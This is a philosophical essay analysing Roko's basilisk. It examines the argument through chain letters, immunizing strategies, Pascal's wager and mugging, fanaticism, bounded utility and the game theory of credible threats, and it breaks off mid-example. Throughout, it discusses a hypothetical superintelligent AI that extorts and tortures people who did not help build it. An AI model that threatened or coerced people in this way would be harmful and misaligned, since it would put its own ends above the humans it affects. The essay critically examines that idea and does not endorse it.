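An argument "proves too much" if its reasoning would also establish something plainly false. In *Proving Too Much*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of someone who tells atheists that they can't deny God's existence because nobody can disprove it. Nobody can disprove Bigfoot's existence either, so by this reasoning we would all have to believe in Bigfoot.

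The blog post *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* makes a similar argument against the popular version, in which people build the AI because they are afraid of it. They could just as well fear an AI that tortures the families of those who didn't build it, one that also tortures anybody who helped the ordinary basilisk, or one that tortures people and farms sweet potatoes. If fear makes the basilisk inevitable, it makes all of these AIs inevitable too, yet some of them would destroy others. The post concludes that the argument shows only that the basilisk is inevitable if it is possible. Even this concedes too much, because two AIs that would destroy each other may each be possible but can't both be inevitable.

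The same objection applies to the basilisk as a guide to action. In the sentence "A powerful agent will punish everyone who hears this and does not do D", D could be "help to build the AI" or "help to prevent the AI", and nobody can do both. A hearer with no other information has no more reason to do one than the other, so she can dismiss the threat without looking for a false premise.

But real threats have this form too. A robber who says "Your money or your life" could have demanded a watch instead, but his victim would be foolish to ignore him for that reason, since she can see him and knows what he demanded. So the objection defeats only people who rely on the form alone, and Roko also gave his AI a motive. A sweet-potato farmer or an AI that punishes its own helpers would need a motive too, though an AI with a rival would have an obvious one for punishing the rival's helpers. Whether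 such threats cancel out depends on how probable each one is, which we can't learn from their shared form.

### Messages that spread by threatening

Chain letters are the best-studied messages of this kind. In *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) analysed 33 versions of one letter, collected between 1980 and 1995. The letter promised good luck to people who passed it on and described the misfortunes of people who hadn't. Recipients seem to have photocopied it until it was barely legible, then retyped it, introducing new errors.

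To find out which versions were most closely related, the three researchers used a compression program, which shrinks a file by removing repetition. If two letters share a lot of text, compressing them together saves much more space than compressing them separately. The researchers scored each pair from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) by the proportion of information the two letters shared, and built a family tree from the scores.

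The letters had 15 different titles and 25 different names for their supposed author. One man's windfall apparently grew from $775,000 to $7,755,000 and then shrank to $7,755. In the older letters a general "lost his life", but in later ones he "lost his wife", and copyists changed "his death" to "her death" to match. The parts that a letter needed for "viability" did not change. The kinds of mishap that befell people who broke the chain varied more, which suggests that a letter did not need any particular disaster, and in two of the letters nobody dies. Bennett and colleagues traced how the letters descended from one another, but did not test whether people copied the more frightening letters more often.

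In a 1983 magazine column on "viral sentences", the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed a system of two claims that a reader had sent him: anyone who does not believe the system will burn in hell, and you have a duty to save others from suffering. Someone who accepts both will try to convert people, although neither claim mentions conversion. The biologist Richard Dawkins had already suggested, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), that the idea of hellfire perpetuates itself through its psychological impact, and he doubted that priests had been clever enough to design it.

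The basilisk is unusual in this family because Roko's AI does not ask anyone to spread the argument, and if hearing it puts people in danger, a kind believer will keep quiet about it. It spread anyway, helped by Yudkowsky's ban, and like the letters it changed in the retelling but kept the punishment.

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is a mistake, often called the genetic fallacy. A warning to boil the water also spreads because it frightens people, and it may well be true. But learning where a claim came from can remove a reason for believing it. Suppose a woman gives the basilisk a 2% chance, partly because so many people have heard of it and some of them are worried. A frightening story would become famous and worry people even if it were false, so she should give up the confidence she based on its fame. The rest depends on Roko's premises, and how the story spread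 has no bearing on those.

### An answer ready for every sceptic

In the popular version the AI punishes people who laugh the argument off. A believer can therefore greet laughter as something the AI foresaw.

In a chapter of philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Here be Dragons* (2011), he and Johan Braeckman study how belief systems survive criticism. They call a defence an "immunizing strategy" if believers bring it in from outside to rescue a theory, and an "epistemic defense mechanism" if it is part of the theory itself, though they admit that the line is often hard to draw. In one of their examples, a water diviner was asked why he left his failures out of his results, and he replied that his powers weren't working at those times.

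Freud's theory included a defence against its critics. He held that everyone has repressed wishes, and that his critics resisted psychoanalysis because it threatened to expose theirs. If he was right, we should expect this resistance and expect it to look like reasonable disagreement. A psychoanalyst could therefore set aside any objection without answering it. Boudry finds the same pattern in a book on alien abductions by the historian David Jacobs, who explained people's disbelief by saying aliens had lulled them into it.

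A correct prediction that people will dismiss the argument supports it only if they are more likely to dismiss it when it is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this support. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds. Suppose a hearer thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI will exist and have its policy, which is odds of 1 to 99. If she expects nine people in ten to dismiss the argument whether or not this is true, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so the odds are still 1 to 99 after she sees people dismiss it.

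Dismissal of the basilisk is evidence for it only if people would be more likely to dismiss the threat if it were real. In that case, people taking the threat seriously would be evidence against it. By the same reasoning, Freud could not consistently treat both his critics' resistance and his patients' agreement as signs that he was right. Likewise, sceptics can't cite people's laughter at the basilisk as evidence against it if they would expect people to laugh even if it were real.

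The basilisk differs from Freud's theory because the AI has a motive for its policy only if the threat works. If the AI expected nearly everyone to laugh, as a believer might say, it had no reason to threaten them. Widespread dismissal is therefore somewhat less likely if the threat is real, so it counts as evidence against the basilisk. That evidence is weak, however, if the AI can identify the few people who would comply or needs only a few to do so.

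A theory that predicts its own rejection isn't always a bad one. The Watergate conspirators hid what they had done, and a reporter who refused to consider any theory that predicted official denials would have missed the story. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers rescued Newton's theory by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They then pointed a telescope at the right part of the sky and found Neptune. Someone who hears about the basilisk can't make a similar check. An AI that doesn't exist yet will be silent whatever its policy is going to be, so its silence gives her no evidence about that policy.

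### Setting aside an argument without finding its flaw

Suppose a hearer has gone through Roko's premises carefully and can't say which is false. John Stuart Mill thought that people who can't refute the reasons on the other side should suspend judgment. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl thinks that such people may sometimes stay as confident as they were.

He begins with easy cases. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and there are trick proofs that 1 equals 0, which usually hide a division by zero. Someone who can't find the fault in these arguments still knows that things move and that 1 is not 0. In another case, a murderer learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He can't explain them, and they might convince a jury that he is innocent, but he still knows that he did it.

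Fantl extends this to some controversial questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Clever people work hard to make false conclusions look convincing. We should therefore expect to meet arguments for them that we can't fault, so we learn little when we do. He argues that this is especially true of amateurs, who are bad at spotting mistakes in unfamiliar kinds of argument.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that an argument is misleading before she examines it. She is an amateur who finds no fault in 60% of misleading arguments on the subject and 90% of sound ones. If she finds no fault in this one, her confidence that it is misleading should fall only to about 98.5%. An expert might miss the fault in just 2% of misleading arguments. With the other figures unchanged, his confidence should fall to about 69% if he finds no fault.

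Fantl's last step is that if you know an argument is misleading, you should not let it change your mind. You may then be closed-minded towards it, by which he means unwilling to become less confident in your own view even if you spend time on the argument and every step still looks right.

Scott Alexander came to a similar view from experience. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he describes a friend who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. He agreed at first, but hours later, according to a repost of the essay, he thought, "Wait, no, that would be a terrible idea." He could out-argue most uneducated people, and they would be wise not to believe everything he proved to them. He had been in their position himself when he read books that rewrote ancient history. The books convinced him, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals.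 Since false arguments in this field sounded as good to him as true ones, he decided to ignore how convincing they were and trust the historians. He applies this policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

A LessWrong user gave similar advice to someone worried about the basilisk. The user said that it can be rational to fall back on common sense when an abstract argument is strange, compelling and hard to check, because anxiety can make a conclusion feel plausible. The worried person objected that this amounts to saying "more people agree with me", and that the majority has often been wrong about things humans did not evolve to deal with.

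Fantl's defence works only for someone who already knows that the conclusion is false. We know that things move because we see them move, but nobody has seen a superintelligence decide whom to punish. A hearer may at least know that detailed predictions about the motives of a machine nobody has built are usually wrong. Even if she can't answer the argument, it need not make her much less sceptical.

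But she may need more than this, because Fantl also links knowledge to action. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you should not drink from it. Philosophers who accept such a link often conclude that knowing something requires stronger evidence when more is at stake. If they are right, a bad enough penalty could prevent a hearer from knowing that she is safe, even if her evidence would have been enough for a smaller risk.

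### What a feeling of silliness is worth

In the eighteenth century, many scholars laughed at reports of stones falling from the sky. After thousands of stones fell near the French town of L'Aigle in 1803, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot gathered evidence there that persuaded most of the doubters. The scholars' sense of what was absurd had been a poor guide because they had no experience of meteorites, not because they were stupid.

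Suppose a woman finds 90% of false claims in an unfamiliar field silly, but also 60% of true ones. If she starts out undecided about a claim and then finds it silly, the chance that it is true falls only from 50% to 40%. If the claim were about her own kitchen, where perhaps 1% of true claims seem silly to her, the same reaction would lower that chance to about 1%. Most people who hear of the basilisk are on much less familiar ground than the scholars were.

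The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, presses this point against Fantl. An amateur's sense that something is obvious is unreliable because it has not been trained on a fair sample of the evidence. Perhaps the amateur should lower her confidence as an expert would after finding no flaw in the argument. Fantl replies that an amateur who knows the conclusion is false can presume that an expert would find the flaw. That is a good answer in ancient history, where there are historians to ask. It is weaker here, because no expert on decision theory has ever observed a superintelligence making a threat.

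Letting sceptics ignore arguments they can't answer also raises a question of fairness, because believers can claim the same right. Fantl allows it only to people who actually know they are right, and he admits that his book doesn't explain how to tell who does. His rule is like saying that you can serve a dish to someone with a peanut allergy if it contains no peanuts, which is true but doesn't help a cook who is mistaken about the ingredients.

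Being entitled to ignore an argument doesn't entitle someone to claim to have refuted it. A person may decide that the basilisk isn't worth an evening of her time. But if a frightened friend asks her what is wrong with it, "it's silly" doesn't answer the question. Fantl sees a difficulty even for people who do engage with the argument. They deceive the friend if they pretend that they might be persuaded, but if they admit that nothing could persuade them, the friend may stop listening. It is probably best to tell the friend which premise one doubts, and how strongly.

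### Critics who disagree about the flaw

The worried LessWrong reader asked for a single, reasonably clear reason not to fear the basilisk, and received several. These included that acausal reasoning does not work at all, that powerful agents would follow acausal norms against extortion, that people can simply commit to refusing, that no human can model a superintelligence well enough for it to need to carry out its threat, and that rival AIs might make opposite demands. The reader considered them and still found no strong reason that everyone accepted.

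Some of the reasons critics give for dismissing the argument conflict. If acausal reasoning never works, acausal norms can't protect anybody. If we know too little about superintelligences to predict their threats, we also know too little to predict that they will be restrained. Some critics seem to have been sure of the conclusion first and found their reasons afterwards. To the extent that they did, their agreement is a single shared gut reaction, and we shouldn't count it again for each reason they give.

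Philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with Zeno's arguments, but this doesn't make anyone doubt that things move. We have excellent evidence of motion that doesn't depend on any reply to Zeno. The basilisk's critics have no evidence of that quality about future AIs, so their case depends more on their replies to the argument.

Conflicting objections to an argument can be stronger together than compatible ones. Suppose two objections each have a 40% chance of being right, and either would defeat the argument. The chance that at least one is right is 64% if they are independent, and 80% if they can't both be right.

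Critics of the basilisk have a similar pair of arguments. If the AI follows causal decision theory, it would seem to have no more reason than Bob to punish anyone afterwards. If it follows a logical decision theory, the people who hear its threat may be able to do the same and adopt a policy of refusing. A critic who could establish both arguments would not need to know which kind of AI to expect. For the first, she must show that the AI would have no other reason to punish people who defied it. For the second, she must show that refusing can be rational even when it turns out badly.

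## Can an enormous penalty outweigh a tiny probability?

Even a critic who wins most of these arguments will not eliminate the chance of punishment. If the punishment is bad enough, even a very small chance of it may still seem worth making sacrifices to avoid. Pascal used this kind of reasoning to recommend belief in God, and philosophers have since found versions that don't depend on God or an infinite reward.

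### Pascal's wager

Pascal thought that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that we all have to live one way or the other, and so have to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out the bet as a table, in which *a*, *b* and *c* stand for any finite amounts of happiness or misery:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite reward | *a* |
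| Wager against God | *b* | *c* |

To find the expected utility of a choice, we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity. Wagering for God therefore has infinite expected utility, however unlikely it is that God exists, while wagering against him has finite expected utility.

Retellings in which the AI tortures people for eternity reverse this table, so that refusing carries a small chance of an infinite loss. But expected utility can't rank the options if each has some chance of the same infinite outcome. The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up a believer, and this chance multiplied by infinity is also infinite. By Pascal's own method, the hamburger is as good a choice as the wager.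 Similarly, a donor who gives the AI everything still has some chance of eternal torture, perhaps because the AI mistakes her for someone else, so complying and refusing both have an expected utility of minus infinity. The threat gives her a reason to comply only if the penalty is finite or she has a better way of comparing infinite penalties.

### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. The stranger's number is far larger still, but takes only a few symbols to write.

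The short description matters because one formal version of Occam's razor assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. Adding an arrow to the stranger's threat makes the program only slightly longer but vastly increases the number of victims, so the harm grows much faster than its probability shrinks. Someone who decides by multiplying the two will hand over the five dollars. Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay, but he worried that an AI built to reason this way would.

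*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a bribe. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal at first sensibly resists, because larger promises are harder to believe. He gives the mugger perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing him 100 livres, but a much lower chance of bringing 20,000. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can therefore expect to gain 100 days for the one he gives up, and he hands over the wallet.

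Pascal's first instinct was good, and some people have tried to turn it into a rule. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that we should be especially doubtful when a random person claims to control the fate of vast numbers of others. This rule may justify dismissing Yudkowsky's mugger, but it is less effective against the basilisk, because an AI can increase its penalty by punishing one person for longer.

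### Is the AI any likelier than the mugger?

The worried LessWrong reader refused to treat the basilisk like the mugging. Few people expect to meet a wizard from outside the Matrix, but many expect a superintelligent AI. The reader did not want to be complacent about a chance of torture, even if it was 1% rather than 50%.

The threat requires more than the existence of a superintelligence, however. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that there will be one. She gives it a 1-in-100 chance of adopting a policy of punishing people from its past, a 1-in-100 chance of then counting her among the offenders and being able to reach her, and a 1-in-100 chance of going through with it. Her overall chance of being punished is then about 1 in 1.1 million. If she thinks each of the last three chances is 1 in 10, it is about 1 in 1,100. Nobody has measured any of these figures, and the chance that the AI would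 go through with it may be far too high, since an AI has little to gain from a punishment that its victims could not have foreseen accurately. Still, the result need not be close to 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the defenders are right that the basilisk is not simply another mugging.

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Beth Singler traces the influence of older religious arguments on the basilisk. She treats the expectation of a singularity with a will of its own as an example of "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns among people who consider themselves secular. She is interested in the tension between this and the LessWrong community, which hopes to perfect human rationality and looks down on religion. The argument's religious ancestry doesn't make it wrong, but it may help explain why people who try to picture a future AI so readily picture a single all-powerful judge. If so, their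 readiness to picture one is little evidence of what AI will be like.

### Gods and machines that want the opposite

The best-known reply to Pascal is that he considered only one possible god. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason the same way. A Catholic who wagers on Pascal's God would lose if the god who exists saves only Muslims.

One can also easily imagine gods who would punish people for following Pascal's advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* describes "the Professor's God", who rewards honest doubt when the evidence is lacking and punishes those who took up belief out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* describes the philosopher Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes exactly the people who wager for him.

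The basilisk has similar competitors, such as the AI in *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* that punishes the basilisk's helpers. The closest match to the Professor's God would be an AI that objects to extortion and punishes people who encourage it by giving in.

| Possible AI | Hearer refuses | Hearer complies |
|---|---|---|
| The basilisk | Punishes her | Leaves her alone |
| A rival of the basilisk | Leaves her alone | Punishes her |
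| An enemy of extortion | Leaves her alone | Punishes her |
| An AI that hates everyone | Punishes her | Punishes her |
| An AI with no such policy | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |

In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan argues that the mere possibility of a god who favours sceptics is not enough to defeat Pascal. The objection is that if the reward is infinite, belief and scepticism both have infinite expected utility, however much likelier one god is than the other. But suppose an urn contains 999,999 black marbles and one white one, and you may have a free lottery ticket that wins if someone draws a black marble, or one that wins if someone draws the white marble. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected utility, yet you would be mad to choose the second. Probabilities must therefore still matter, and Duncan preserves their role by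 replacing infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number. The rival gods then help the sceptic only if they are likely enough.

### How exact the cancellation must be

The same reasoning applies to rival AIs. Let *D* be the harm of the punishment and *K* what the hearer loses by complying. Let *p* be her chance of being punished if she refuses, and *q* her chance if she complies. In the table, the first and fourth rows contribute to *p*, and the second, third and fourth to *q*. The AI that hates everyone, in the fourth row, adds the same amount to both, so it makes no difference to her choice.

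If she refuses, her expected loss is *pD*. If she complies, it is *qD* + *K*. Complying is therefore better only if

(*p* − *q*)*D* > *K*.

Suppose that *p* is 1.00 in a million, *q* is 0.99 in a million, *D* is a billion and *K* is 5. The two dangers nearly cancel, but *p* is larger by one in a hundred million. Multiplied by a billion, that difference comes to 10, which is more than 5, so she should comply.

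| *q* (in a million) | Expected loss if she refuses | Expected loss if she complies | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 1,000 | 995 | Comply |
| 0.995 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Either |
| 1.000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | Refuse |
| 1.010 | 1,000 | 1,015 | Refuse |

Refusing is the better choice here only if *q* is more than 99.5% of *p*. If the harm is a trillion instead of a billion, *q* has to be more than 99.9995% of *p*. As the harm grows, the loss from complying becomes negligible, and the choice comes to depend only on which of the two probabilities is larger. Yudkowsky noticed this in 2007, writing that unless the probabilities cancel exactly, the tiny differences between them will dominate everything else an expected-utility maximiser cares about.

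So it isn't enough to say that every basilisk has an equal and opposite one. People who say this rarely mean that the two are equal to within half a percent, and they couldn't check whether that was true.

### Which chance is larger?

Defenders of Pascal have argued that his God is more likely to exist than rival gods. The philosopher Jeff Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". William Lycan and George Schlesinger favor a perfect God because that is the simplest hypothesis, just as scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits their data.

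People who fear the basilisk give two reasons for taking it more seriously than its rivals. The first is that the original basilisk is the best known, which makes it the natural focal point for any AI that wants to influence the past. The second is that it is simpler. Almost any AI could pursue its goals better if it existed, so it seems safe to predict that it would want people to help create it. An AI that punishes the helpers of another AI needs a more complicated explanation. One worried reader compared this with chess, where we can't predict the moves of a program that plays far better than we do, but we can predict that it will usually value a queen more than a pawn.

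Critics on LessWrong answered that we know the rules of chess and have watched many games, whereas nobody has a good theory of how superintelligences would treat people in their past. They also doubted that fame among people today has much to do with which AI eventually gets built. And if helping one AI makes another less likely, the second has as much reason to deter that help as the first has to demand it. The reader suggested that AIs without human values might all agree to extort us, since each would gain by it. One critic replied that such AIs would probably differ from one another as much as they differ from us, and saw no reason to expect an alliance.

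The basilisk's fame is a weaker argument than it looks, because it raises both the chance that the basilisk will punish people who don't help it and the chance that a rival will punish those who do. A rival can't deter people from helping the basilisk unless they have heard of it, so the better known the basilisk is, the more reason a rival has to punish its helpers. The argument from simplicity is better, since an AI that wants to exist does seem more likely than one with a special interest in punishing another's supporters. But the hearer also has to know what would help. Money given to reduce existential risk might bring a powerful AI sooner, or it might make people more careful and delay it. It might also favour a kind AI over a cruel one. If a donor can't tell which AI her money will help, she also can't tell which one it will offend.

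Duncan similarly concludes that the wager doesn't favour either side. He allows that scripture gives a little support to a god who saves only Christians. But he also argues that a perfect being who left us without enough evidence would be less unjust in rewarding people who withheld belief for that reason than in rewarding people who believed anyway. He thinks both gods are extremely unlikely, and that human judgment isn't fine enough to tell whether one is a thousandth of a percent likelier than the other.

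Suppose the hearer is sure that *p* and *q* differ by one in a hundred million, but not which is larger. If she is 60% confident that it is *p*, her expected difference is only a fifth as big (60% minus 40%). With a harm of a billion, complying would then prevent an expected loss of 2 but cause a loss of 5, so she should refuse. She would have to be more than 75% confident for complying to be worth it. With a harm of ten billion, the threshold falls to 52.5%. If she can't put any figure on her confidence, expected utility doesn't determine what she should do, and she may refuse without being irrational. But if she thinks it even slightly more likely that *p* is larger, a large enough penalty will make complying the better choice.

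### Putting a limit on the harm

The trouble comes from letting *D* grow without end, so one remedy is to limit how bad an outcome can be. Suppose no outcome, however long it lasts, counts as a loss of more than 100 million. In the example above, complying would then save the hearer at most 1, which is less than the 5 she would give up, so she would refuse.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why such limits are hard to accept. In their example, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years for another 0.1% reduction in your chance of getting anything, and keeps multiplying the years by ten on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, your ticket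 is for 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

Each trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket is plainly worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three unwelcome implications. A "reckless" theory implies that the whole series of trades is worth making. A "timid" theory implies that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability. Any other theory implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

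The same choice arises in reverse for penalties. Someone who is reckless about suffering will accept many years of it for certain to escape a minute chance of vastly more. The basilisk relies on this attitude, which Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, includes in his definition of fanaticism: for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some greater disaster is even worse. Someone who is timid about suffering can ignore the basilisk, but will make strange choices elsewhere. She might refuse to replace a 10% risk of a billion years of torture with a 10.1% risk of a thousand years, because both penalties are close to the limit of how bad she thinks an outcome can be.

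Beckstead and Thomas are particularly sceptical of limits on badness, since another year of a miserable life doesn't seem to matter less because many came before it. They also object that limits make our choices depend on things we can't affect. If value has a ceiling, and enough wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, then rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost no value. A limit that applies only within one person's life removes the dependence on distant galaxies, but that person's choices would still depend on a past they can't change. A man who had already suffered terribly would have hardly any reason to avoid another century of torture.

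### Ignoring very small chances

The other main remedy is to round the probability down without changing the estimate of the harm. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that in some situations, people who always maximise expected utility will almost certainly end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". He would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* supports the practice in some cases on epistemic grounds. Such grounds seem strong here, since a person who says "one in a million" about the basilisk could as easily have said "one in a billion".

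It is hard to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore. A shortcut home with a one-in-a-million chance of death may not be worth worrying about, but someone who takes it 10,000 times runs a total risk of about 1%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that a person who ignores unlikely possibilities becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something far worse. Such a person would see no reason to press a button that made the basilisk a thousand times less likely, even if pressing it had no downside.

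It also matters how we divide up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas point out that "ten years of happy life" covers countless slightly different lives, each extremely improbable, so if we ignored every improbable outcome, we would ignore them all. A believer could use this to defend the basilisk argument by grouping the basilisk with every other way a future machine might torture her, until their combined probability passed the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a more careful rule, on which we ask how likely an outcome *at least this bad* is and, if its probability is below the threshold, use such outcomes only to break ties. Since complying requires a real sacrifice, there would be no tie to break, and the hearer would refuse. They don't endorse the rule, however, because it is still a form of timidity.

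Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, doubts that our reluctance to act on tiny chances deserves much weight. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% risk of catastrophic loss. If we treat a 1% chance as zero, our intuitions about a one-in-a-trillion chance are a poor guide to how we should act.

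But Wilkinson defends fanaticism about moral value, and he is more sympathetic to Monton about choices that concern a person's own life. A standard argument for maximising expected value is that gains and losses average out over many repetitions. Monton replies that we live only once, and not long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson thinks this reply has some force when a person is choosing for herself, but less in morality, where countless people make such bets and a few may succeed. The basilisk threatens the hearer herself, so even a convinced moral fanatic may refuse to make sacrifices to protect herself from it.

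Roko's donors can't so easily dismiss the threat as improbable, because they were also trying to save the world. Dylan Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), points out how fanatical expected-value reasoning about existential risks becomes. A donor who dismisses the basilisk merely because it is improbable can't consistently give her savings for an equally small chance of preventing extinction. Yudkowsky accepts the point. He has said that people who work on existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities of large effects, and don't need to, because some of the available work has a reasonable chance of success.

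It may be possible to refuse to comply without insisting that everyone should refuse. Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that a general ban on fanatical choices conflicts with some very plausible principles, including that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He finds the positive case for fanaticism less secure. He thinks people who dislike fanaticism should allow for incomplete preferences, so that someone may have no settled ranking of a modest certain loss against a tiny chance of an enormous one. A hearer with such preferences could refuse the basilisk's demand without making a mistake, but she couldn't accuse someone who complied of making one.

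All these remedies are for minute chances. The worried reader spoke of 1%, and people insure against much smaller risks than that. If refusing carries a 1% chance of punishment and complying a 0.9% chance, then complying is worth 100,000 even when the loss is capped at 100 million. Someone who starts from those figures needs a reason to lower them. The most likely source of one is the AI's motives, since it would have to carry out a punishment that could no longer gain it anything.

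## When is a threat credible?

Game theorists call a threat credible if the threatener would still have a reason to carry it out after a refusal, and their standard rule is to ignore threats that aren't credible. By the time Roko's AI exists, people will already have given or withheld their donations, so it would lose something by punishing those who held back and gain nothing. Bob is in the same position when he finds that Alice has left no money.

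### A small game of blackmail

Suppose a hearer can pay a threatener 10 or refuse. If she refuses, the threatener can punish her or relent.

| What happens | Hearer | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −10 | +10 |
| She refuses and it punishes her | −100 | −1 |
| She refuses and it relents | 0 | 0 |

Both players know these figures and care about nothing else. Backward induction starts with the last move. After a refusal, the threatener gets −1 by punishing and 0 by relenting, so it relents. The hearer can work this out in advance. She expects to lose 10 by paying and nothing by refusing, so she refuses.

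Another pair of plans also looks stable. The hearer pays, and the threatener intends to punish her if she doesn't. If she refused, she would lose 100 instead of 10. As long as she pays, the threatener gets its 10 whatever it intends, because it never has to carry out the punishment. Game theorists call this kind of stable outcome a Nash equilibrium. She would pay even if punishment were uncertain, as long as its probability were above one in ten.

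The German economist Reinhard Selten found a way to exclude such cases. He required the players' plans to be best responses to each other in every "subgame", roughly any part of the game that starts at one player's decision, even if nobody expects to reach it. After a refusal, the subgame is the threatener's choice between punishing, which yields −1, and relenting, which yields 0. The plan to punish therefore fails Selten's requirement, and the hearer no longer has a reason to pay. The only "subgame perfect" equilibrium is the one in which the hearer refuses and the threatener relents.

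Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, uses an example to show how much a threat's credibility depends on the threatener's preferences. A challenger can provoke a crisis, the defender can resist or give in, and a challenger who meets resistance can attack or back down. The challenger loses 10 by backing down. In a war, a weak challenger would lose 12 but a tough one only 1. The weak challenger would back down if the defender resisted, so she would resist, and he therefore doesn't provoke a crisis. The tough challenger would attack, so the defender would give in, and he therefore provokes one. Both games have the same three Nash equilibria in which nobody chooses at random, so Nash equilibrium alone can't distinguish the two cases. Neither case leads to war if the defender knows which challenger she faces, but Slantchev adds that in most real crises she can't be certain.

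The basilisk's hearers are even less certain, and many retellings make the AI tough without explaining why. Zagare makes a similar complaint about some Cold War theorists in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*. To explain why the superpowers never fought, these theorists had to assume that leaders were rational when another state deterred them but irrational when they threatened mutual destruction. The popular story likewise has a hearer who weighs her losses rationally and an AI that wastes resources on revenge.

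### Binding oneself to punish

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, considers a victim who can comply or resist and a threatener who can respond to resistance by accepting it or punishing the victim. The threat is usually hard to believe because punishing the victim would leave the threatener worse off than accepting resistance. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat more credible: threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, stake something they would lose by not following through, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational, as some, like Hitler, really are.

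A forfeit can make the threat in the small game credible. Suppose the threatener deposits 5 with a third party, who will keep the money if the threatener fails to punish a refusal. Relenting would then cost the threatener 5, while punishing would still cost 1, so it would punish. Knowing this, the hearer pays, and the threatener gets its deposit back.

Schelling noted that a threatener can also make a threat credible by handing the decision to someone else. An extortionist who would rather not hurt anyone can employ a thug who enjoys it. But the hearer must learn of the arrangement before she chooses. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy life on Earth after a nuclear attack, but doesn't tell the Americans in time.

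By the time Roko's AI could lodge a deposit or destroy its own options, the donors would have made their choices, so it would gain nothing by binding itself to carry out the threat. A deposit also needs a third party strong enough to keep it, and an AI in control of the future could probably take it back. The AI's builders could bind it in advance, but then the hearer has to ask what they would gain. A separate argument is that an AI that followed a logical decision theory might need no such device, because it might already regard itself as bound.

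Seeming irrational is also a difficult way to make a threat credible. Schiller quotes Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", which was that if the North Vietnamese believed he might do anything to stop the war, their leader would soon be begging for peace. Yet the war went on for years, even though Nixon could send messages and move bombers to create this impression. An AI that doesn't exist yet has no behavior for the hearer to observe, so her idea of a vengeful machine comes from her own imagination or from Roko.

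### Reputation and the twenty towns

A threatener may also punish one person to frighten the next. Selten tested this idea in 1978 with a story about a chain store that has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 there and the competitor earns 1 elsewhere. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

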